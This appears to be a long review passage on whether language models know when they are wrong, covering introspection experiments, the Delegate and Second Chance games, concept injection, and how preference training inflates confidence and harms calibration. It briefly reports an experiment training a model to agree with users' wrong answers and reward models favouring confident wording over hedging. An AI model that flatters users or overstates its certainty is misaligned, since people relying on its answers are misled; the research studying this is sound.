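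Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Qwen3 32B's accuracy in non-reasoning mode rose from 4.5% to 79%, compared with 89% in reasoning mode. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Every item in these tests contains an error, so the tests do not measure how often a model would abandon a correct answer after "Wait".

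Labelling an answer as the model's own can also make the model less likely to change it when clearly invited to reconsider. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer, and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. When the researchers said that the first answer had come from another model, the two rates were nearly the same (31.3% hidden, 33.2% shown).

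In an easier task, choosing the even number out of two, the model switched 74.5% of the time when the researchers showed it a wrong answer as its own, so it was not just copying what it saw. Sticking with an answer is also not always a mistake, since some of the changes made when the answer is hidden are random variation between two attempts. A second-order judge should also give its own answer some weight as evidence. But the model gave weight to an answer only when the answer was presented as its own, and its confidence in that answer rose without any new information about the city.

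Presenting a model's answer as someone else's should therefore remove this kind of bias toward its own answers. It would help less with the errors that Jin and colleagues found, which models accepted without being told whose they were. Checking with a different model or asking a different question is more likely to help with those errors.

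## Whether error awareness comes from introspection or from cues in the question

A model can predict many of its errors from cues in the question, without introspection. For example, the exact date of an old video game update is hard for nearly everyone, and a model that lowers its confidence whenever a question looks obscure will predict its errors better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Any observer who read the same questions could do as well. Experiments suggest that much of the apparent self-knowledge of language models comes from such cues. Some also find that models use information about themselves that an observer lacks, but the effect is small.

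The difference between introspection and cues matters most for questions that look easy but that one particular model gets wrong. Cues in the question give no warning of these errors, so only information about the model itself could help. If a model uses only cues, a different model could warn the user equally well.

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The most direct test is to train a second model to predict the first model's behaviour and see whether it does so as well as the first model predicts its own. Researchers can also measure how hard each question looks and control for that statistically. Many experiments study what models do instead of what they say about themselves, because training text is full of people describing their own doubts, and a model can imitate them. Behaviour alone does not rule out cues, though,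 because a model can also act on cues in the question.

### Comparison with an outside predictor

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Looking Inward*. They trained models on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. They also trained a different model on the same facts about the first one, and compared the two on sets of prompts that neither had seen in training.

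| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outside predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o was generally the stronger model, but it predicted Llama's short replies much less accurately than Llama did. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions about itself partly shifted too. They matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had seen no hypothetical questions about the new behaviour.

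The advantage is narrow. Before the training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. After it, they still could not predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its reply internally and then identifies the property in question, which would be possible only for short replies. The model had no advantage in the last row of the table, which is the closest to error awareness. Predicting an answer is also different from predicting an error, since a model may predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia without predicting that this is wrong.

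Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a more basic objection. A model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model does, simply because it resembles itself more. A fair test compares it with a nearly identical model, so their 21 open models included versions that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

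For pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, they measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), when a prompt asks which sentence is better

The stated preference was averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

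On 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed at least a little, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and it was about as high between twin models. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result for Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The models answered the grammar questions accurately, so they had understood what the prompt asked.

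A model can have little self-advantage over a twin with almost identical probabilities, so comparing twins alone would be weak evidence against introspection. But Song and colleagues also found no advantage over less similar models after adjusting for similarity. Both their result and Binder's may be right, because Binder's models showed a self-advantage only after training, and Song and colleagues did not train theirs.

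Neither experiment tests whether models can predict their own mistakes. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. When the models saw the answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they saw only the questions, neither predicted its own success better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Always predicting success would have been about 78% accurate, so these two figures are weak evidence by themselves.

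Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the graded answers of eight models. Its judgements of the answers of Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own confidence. This shows that a separate model trained on past results can be far more useful for judging a model's answers than that model's own untrained judgement. It does not show that Llama lacks private information about its errors, because Llama had no such training.

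A model's private information about its own correctness may also be hard to detect because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Signals in Llama's activations that predict its own failures therefore also predict Qwen's fairly well.

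The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before any answer. Over all the questions, a model's own activations were generally no better for this than another model's. When the researchers kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which appeared in all nine comparisons. They had no advantage on maths.

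This is the clearest evidence that a model has some private information about whether it will be right, but the 5% may be too high. On questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, Qwen is wrong whenever Llama is right. Any information in Llama's activations about its own success therefore misleads a prediction of Qwen's, so selecting these questions puts the outside predictor at a disadvantage. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it states its confidence.

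*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no privileged access on a related task, in which models predicted how a change in the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. After training on the same examples, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a language model can answer each question or hand it to a teammate.

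1. The model first takes a baseline test on its own. There are two sets of questions, 447 on science from GPQA and 500 on general facts from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.
2. A prompt shows the model 50 of these questions with its own answers, which usually carry no marks, and shows whether the teammate got each one right. The teammate is simulated, so Ackerman can set its accuracy.
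3. The model sees a new question and either answers it or hands it over. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.
4. Ackerman compares its choices with its baseline results on the same questions.

If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the best strategy for a model is to answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%. A model that cannot tell which questions it knows can still hand over more questions to a better teammate, as nearly all the models did, but it cannot pick out the questions that the teammate is more likely than it is to answer correctly.

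An interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, compared accuracy in the game with baseline accuracy, when the model had to answer every question. Eight of 11 models did better than chance would predict on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual ones. The format explained much of this difference, since several models that failed on the factual questions succeeded when they could choose from a list.

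However, accuracy in the game is a poor measure of self-knowledge. A model can identify which questions are hard for it and still score badly because it hands over too many, or because the new prompt changes its answers. In the later paper, models' answers in the game differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time. Ackerman therefore switched to partial correlations, which measure how closely a model's choices follow its baseline results after controlling for other variables. These variables were the question's subject, answer type, length and share of non-letter characters, along with human difficulty ratings for the science questions. Where token probabilities were available, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

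Many of the 17 models still chose better than these cues would allow, but not by much. The highest partial correlation between answering a question and getting it right at baseline was 0.3, so baseline correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation that the cues left unexplained. Few models showed a clear effect on all four sets of questions.

Part of the problem may be that a model's internal confidence only weakly predicts whether it is right. Token probabilities separated right from wrong baseline answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also correlated the choices with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. This partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, meaning that entropy explained about a quarter of the remaining variation in its choices.

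Newer models did better on both measures. For baseline correctness, the trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets and just missed significance on the fourth. The models date from 2024 to August 2025, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued.

The choices also followed cues that a self-aware model should have ignored. Several models handed over more of the factual questions with numerical answers, even though they had scored above their average on those at baseline. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted handing over were signs that the model would do well. This is much easier to explain if the models followed a general idea of which questions are difficult than if they used information about their own states.

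The most practical test is whether the team does better than either member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, beating its better member by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones. In most other cases the team did substantially worse than its better member. Some of these failures occurred because the model was reluctant to hand questions to its teammate. GPT-5 in its non-thinking mode was the most reluctant, and some models hesitated even when the teammate had been right every time.

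A model can succeed at the game without assessing its own knowledge. Suppose it must reply with A, B, C or D to answer, or T to hand the question over. If it is unsure, its probability spreads over the four letters, and T may be the most likely reply because no single letter has much probability. Ackerman tested for this by having some of the models decide first and answer later. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

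The statistical controls can remove only the cues that were measured. One control is a model's prediction of how hard people will find a question, but questions that are hard for people are not always hard for language models. Since models tend to fail on the same questions, some of the remaining correlation may reflect some questions being hard for all models. Adding the baseline results of the other 16 models as a control would show how much.

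The case for studying behaviour instead of self-reports is fairly strong here. When Ackerman asked the same models how confident they were, their replies followed the surface cues more closely than their choices in the game did, and in most cases followed entropy less closely. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices without being asked, and it put its own earlier score at 11 out of 50 in one explanation and 32 out of 50 in another, although the score had not changed.

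### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. The model sees a question from the baseline test again, with a prompt that says its previous answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and instructs it to give a different one. The prompt does not show the previous answer, so to succeed the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

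Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so a control prompt says only that the previous response "was lost in transmission". The score is

normalised lift = (change rate when told "wrong" − change rate when told "lost") / (1 − change rate when told "lost")

A model that changes 60% of its answers when told those answers were wrong, and 20% when told they were lost, has a lift of 0.5. The best models had a lift of about 0.5, and newer models again tended to do better.

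A model could also raise its score by guessing at random, picking an option to which it had given a low probability, or making its answers noisier. Ackerman checked for these strategies in 12 models that return token probabilities. If a model deliberately avoids its old answer, it should often switch to the option it had ranked second. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it switched to that option 57% of the time on the science questions and 71% on the factual ones, while chance would give 33%. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the checks on both sets of questions.

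The models rank differently in the two games. In the interim analysis, GPT-4.1 was notably worse than GPT-4o at deciding when to hand over a question in the Delegate Game, but it passed every check in the Second Chance Game. DeepSeek Chat's choices in the Delegate Game followed its baseline results on all four sets, but in the Second Chance Game it did not change its science answers significantly more often when told they were wrong. In a summary of the work, Ackerman (2026) concludes that the games measure separate skills. This inference rests on the pattern of successes and failures, not on a correlation between the two scores, but it makes sense, since people can be sure that they know a name before they can recall it.

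The Second Chance Game does not directly test error awareness, because the prompt tells the model that its answer was wrong. It also doesn't compare the model's performance with that of an outside predictor. Two models often favour the same option, so a different model might avoid the first model's original answer about as well. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, although an answer they had been sure of should be the easiest to predict and avoid.

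### Injecting a concept

Some researchers avoid the problem of cues by changing a model's internal state while keeping the text the same. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations when a prompt mentioned a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations during another conversation, to push the model towards thinking about bread. He told the model that such injections were possible and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported no injections in 100 trials without one.

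The ability to detect injections seems to arise after pretraining. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The post-trained version detected some injections with no false positives, and it did best in its usual role as an assistant.

A "yes" in these tests may mean only that something seems odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Both often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and 75% of Qwen3 235B's wrong guesses were "apple". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself. At other layers it reported its own injections more often, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not fully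 explain the results.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often classified these prompts as injections. The models still could not tell these prompts from injections when they had a separate option for text that tries to manipulate them.

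A more recent experiment is harder to explain by a general sense of oddness alone. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked words and asked the model to name the word or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Random changes of the same size did not produce this result. The researchers used only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate, so the figures are close to a best case. With two of the six labelling schemes, Llama 3.1 8B also reported a position in most trials that had no injection.

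Singh and colleagues also raise a philosophical objection that better scores would not answer. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, so a report can depend on those states without the model inspecting them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold would detect injections, but it would not represent its own state as a state. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not merely put it into words. Lederman and Mahowald add that the models resemble people on one influential psychological theory, which holds that people sense that something unusual has happened in their minds and then invent an account of what it was. These replies show that the objection sets a higher standard than some theories set for people, but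 not that models meet it. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate monitoring process. Zou and colleagues did find that different parts of the network control whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change, but an alarm that also gives a location would have two such parts as well.

### Why noticing an ordinary mistake is different

Even a model that detected every injection might be unable to notice its own mistakes. An injected concept is a large disturbance that does not fit the context, so a model can detect it by noticing something unusual. An ordinary mistake, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, may involve nothing unusual. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues that found that a model's internal states look the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one. That cannot hold for every error, given the signal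 Kumaran and colleagues found just after the answer, but it may explain why many errors go unnoticed.

A model that knows the capital of Australia can reject "Sydney" without examining its own state, because whether the answer is correct depends on a fact about Australia, not about the model. A model could therefore be good at finding its errors but unable to detect injections, or the reverse. The injection experiments did not measure how well the same models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they cannot show whether models with one ability tend to have the other.

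In another experiment, which comes closer to error checking, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own. It apparently compares what it said with what it had been about to say. Such a check could catch an unlikely word picked because of a high temperature setting, but not "Sydney", which the model meant to say.

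## Instruction tuning and training on human preferences

Training a language model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer makes it more accurate and much more confident, but usually less well calibrated. It is less clear whether the model also gets worse at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, because most studies of this training report ECE but not AUROC. The available comparisons suggest that token probabilities keep much of their information about errors. Stated confidence can lose nearly all of that information if the training rewards the model for sounding sure.

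### What each stage rewards

A base model learns to predict text one token at a time. Training reduces its average loss, which for each token is

loss = −log P(token that came next)

The average loss is lowest when the model gives each token its actual probability of occurring. If a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, a probability of 0.7 gives a lower average loss than 0.6 or 0.9. Statisticians call such a loss proper, and it pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities. Developers then usually add three stages.

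1. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning. The model trains on example conversations in which an assistant does what a user asks. The loss is the same as before, but the text now has a chat format, with markers that show who is speaking.
2. Reward modelling. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Its loss is −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer), where σ turns any number into a probability.
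3. Reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its instruction-tuned version. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the last two stages by training the model directly on the compared pairs. Both methods train the model to give more probability to answers people prefer, without training it to match its probabilities to how often answers are right.

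### Base and tuned models compared

The first evidence came from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The base models tested, which had up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the larger ones were better calibrated. Versions trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens a model's probabilities, largely fixed this. Calibration curves in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed a similar deterioration after RLHF.

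Developers have rarely published such curves since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The evidence therefore comes mostly from open models whose developers also release the base version.

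Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide the most systematic comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave MMLU questions to six open models from three families and measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. They tested the base version of each model with a plain prompt, and the tuned version with both that prompt and the chat format. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B.

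| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 74.4% | 0.223 | 0.226 |
| Tuned, chat format | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.245 |

Across the six models, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. It is therefore a minor cause of both increases, although nearly everyone uses these models in that format.

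The averages combine very different results. With the plain prompt, tuning raised ECE by 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B but by 32 points in Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, ECE rose less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

"Tuned" here means the version that the developer released, after all its post-training, so this comparison cannot show which stage made calibration worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This would be expected, because base training and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss and DPO does not.

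### More confidence in the model's own answers

Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. They then asked, in three different ways, how likely the answer was to be correct. The table gives the extra confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

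| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Models are more confident in their own answers than in the user's, which is the opposite of what deference to the user would produce. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model is more confident in its own answer because it assumes it would not have given a low-confidence answer.

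However, the models had not chosen most of these "own" answers. The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one after another, so three of the four were wrong, and many were answers the model would never have given. As in Tsui's experiment with inserted mistakes, the result shows the effect of an answer appearing in the assistant's turn, which may differ from the effect of the model having produced it. The final question also changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

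The effect does not depend on seeing a list of options. It also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options, where the average gap was 8 to 20 points. But it varied greatly between models. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence was only about 2 points higher for its own answers, while Qwen3 30B's was 35 points higher when stated as a percentage and 46 points higher when stated as a phrase.

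Presenting the answer as the user's is an easy way to reduce calibration error. It lowered average ECE from 0.61 to 0.43 for percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases. These errors are large partly because the models judged three wrong options for every right one, so a habit of saying "high" raises the error more than it would if each model judged only its chosen answer. A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but even when the options were presented as the user's, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked. With the options in the assistant's turn, it was between 198% and 315%.

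The experiment does not show which stage of training creates the effect, because a base model has no turn of its own in a conversation to use for comparison.

### Why preference training raises confidence

One cause is that reward models prefer confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to each answer from a test set for reward models. Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the good answer had a low score and the bad answer had a high one, they chose the bad answer much more often than before.

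*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a related bias in the reward model of OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. People relied on plain and emphatic statements about equally often (86% and 89% of the time), but on hedged ones only 10% of the time. The reward model mainly penalizes expressions of doubt, so training on its scores encourages a model to drop hedges even when they are justified.

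A second proposed cause would operate even if no answer mentioned confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. The standard formula for the best result of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty shows how this can happen:

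P(answer) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers and people prefer the first 60% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this preference scores the first answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, just as people would choose it. If β is 0.1, it gives the first answer 98% of the time. A mild preference has become near certainty, although nobody has learned anything new about which answer is right.

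Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that this habit spreads from the training pairs to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. They found ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 in four models after preference training. These figures fit the explanation but are only weak evidence for it, because other causes of overconfidence would produce similar ones. They also chose these four models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. Preference training therefore does not always harm calibration this much.

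A third suggestion is that models become overconfident by learning to agree with users. The evidence for this is weak. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3 8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer that the user suggested and −1 for contradicting it. Using words such as "certainly" and "definitely" added up to 0.5 to the reward. After 750 training steps, the model's ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 38% of the time.

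The experiment therefore did not find the "collapse" in the title. An effect could still exist, because the training may have been too weak to produce one. Qwen3 8B was already instruction-tuned, and it corrected the user's wrong answer in two of the three examples that Sahoo checked before the training. The test questions also contained no suggestion from a user, so the test would not detect a model that had learned to be overconfident only when someone proposes an answer.

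### Inflated confidence and lost discrimination

ECE may have risen because training made a model more confident in all its answers but still less confident in the doubtful ones than in the rest, or because training made it equally confident in all of them. ECE can rise by the same amount in both cases. Suppose that before training, a model is 90% confident in 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% confident in another 20, of which 8 are right.

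| | Before training | Inflated | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 80 answers (72 right) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Confidence in the 20 answers (8 right) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Checking the inflated model's 20 least confident answers will find 12 of its 20 errors. The flattened model's confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, and 20 answers picked at random would contain about four errors.

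Early evidence pointed to some real loss in token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B on ECE and on a measure they call AUC. This is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident. Unlike AUROC, it also falls when a model gets more questions wrong, even if its confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well. Cacioli's trivia results for Llama 3 8B suggest a modest loss, since the tuned version's token probabilities were only slightly less informative than the base version's.

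Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, but their Brier scores (O + C − R) allow a rough estimate of R, the part that reflects discrimination, for a larger model. When a model judges all four options of every question, exactly a quarter are right, so O is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 in every version. C, the calibration part, is at least the square of ECE and is tiny when ECE is small, so the Brier score gives an estimate of R when ECE is small and a lower limit otherwise. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 70B and use the probability of replying "true" as the measure of confidence.

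| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | ECE | Brier score | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.027 | 0.099 | about 0.09 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.074 | 0.103 | at least 0.09 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer shown as the user's | 0.022 | 0.116 | about 0.07 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer shown as its own | 0.113 | 0.183 | at least 0.02 |

With the plain prompt, tuning nearly tripled ECE but does not seem to have reduced discrimination. The chat format apparently reduced discrimination by about a fifth, even when the answer was shown as the user's. The last row is too uncertain to interpret because its large ECE makes the limit loose.

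The same calculation shows that a base model's good calibration can be nearly worthless. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an excellent ECE of 0.021 on this test, but its Brier score was 0.188. A model that gave every option a confidence of 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Tuning raised Gemma's ECE to 0.65, but there was hardly any discrimination to lose. (These estimates concern how well a model separates right options from wrong ones, including options it would never choose. They therefore reflect its knowledge as well as its error awareness.)

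Preference training can do more harm to another signal, the agreement between several answers to the same question. If a model gives ten different answers, it is probably guessing. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions. The tuned version of Qwen3 14B gave essentially the same answer all ten times on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base version. On such questions, agreement is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5 by definition. Token probabilities still carried a little information on questions of this kind in a larger set, with an AUROC of about 0.60.

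In a separate series of models built from Mistral 7B, the share of questions for which the model repeated a single answer was 0% in the base version, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after DPO. It was only 0.5% in a Llama model with a different recipe for preference training. This loss of variety therefore comes mainly from preference training, but its size depends heavily on how the developer does that training.

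### When training rewards stated confidence

The clearest before-and-after figures for stated confidence come from Leng and colleagues, who trained a supervised version of Llama 3 8B with PPO in two ways. One was ordinary PPO, with prompts that did not ask for confidence. The other added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the biased reward model scored the model's stated confidence along with its answer. The table averages their published results over six datasets, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

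| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.9% | 0.39 | 0.560 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 0.35 | 0.562 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 58.8% | 0.40 | 0.522 |

Ordinary PPO made the model more accurate and left its discrimination unchanged. The model's ECE fell in nine of the twelve tests, although Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO worsens both calibration and AUROC. That description fits their other model, Mistral 7B, slightly better. When Mistral answered without reasoning, its average ECE and AUROC both worsened very slightly, from 0.396 to 0.401 and from 0.550 to 0.540.

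Asking Llama for its confidence during PPO training made that confidence worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On science questions answered without reasoning, its AUROC was 0.61 before PPO, 0.65 after ordinary PPO and 0.50 after PPO with requests for confidence. The training prompts alone do not explain the drop. Leng and colleagues repeated the training with the same prompts, but first trained the reward model to score good answers higher when they came with high confidence and bad answers higher when they came with low confidence. Llama's average AUROC on direct answers was then 0.56, compared with 0.51 with the biased reward model. A reward model's bias toward high confidence can therefore destroy discrimination as well as inflate confidence, at least in a small model that had little discrimination before training.

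Stated confidence is more fragile, probably because it has a ceiling. The models in this experiment rated their confidence from 0 to 10. If training pushes an 8 and a 9 both up to 10, the difference between them is lost. Token probabilities can preserve such a difference, because 0.99 and 0.9999 are still distinct even when both are far too high.

Stated confidence can also be better calibrated than other signals and still be less useful. Tian and colleagues compared tuned models' stated confidence with how often the models gave the same answer in ten attempts. For Llama 2 70B on trivia questions, stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.07 against 0.15), but its AUC was lower (0.79 against 0.87). Claude 1 showed the same pattern. Some of the AUC difference may come from accuracy, since the most common of ten answers is probably right more often than a single answer.

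### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts each confidence value into a new one, using a rule fitted to a sample of answers marked right or wrong. In the invented example above, the rule for the inflated model turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.84 into 0.40, which restores the original confidence exactly. The flattened model has the same confidence in every answer, so the best rule can only turn 0.96 into 0.80, which leaves AUROC at 0.5. Recovering the lost difference in confidence between answers requires another source of information, such as the model's internal activations or a second model.

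Temperature scaling is the simplest common method. It divides the logarithm of every probability by a temperature T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.80, and 0.80 becomes 0.64. The answers stay in the same order of confidence, so AUROC cannot change. With more than two options, the order of some answers can change, but usually not by much.

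*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an extreme example of overconfidence. In a collaborative task with images, GPT-4.1 got 53% of its 554 item placements right, but its average confidence, taken from token probabilities, was 97%. A temperature of 16.5 lowered average confidence to 53%, matching accuracy, and cut ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance, so the correction did not make confidence a better guide to which placements were wrong.

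A recalibrated model can even have a nearly perfect ECE and almost no discrimination. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5 nano judged texts from a humour dataset. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right, cut the model's ECE from 0.270 to 0.008. Its Brier score was still 0.233, close to the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 50%. The corrected confidence therefore barely distinguished right judgements from wrong ones.

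Training a model to have a low ECE carries the same risk. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained a model on a calibration loss alone, it moved towards random guessing, with an accuracy of 25% and an ECE near zero. Training on exam questions with the right answers worked better, cutting the ECE of their four models from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07 and raising accuracy by one to four points. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning on stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score but lowered AUROC.

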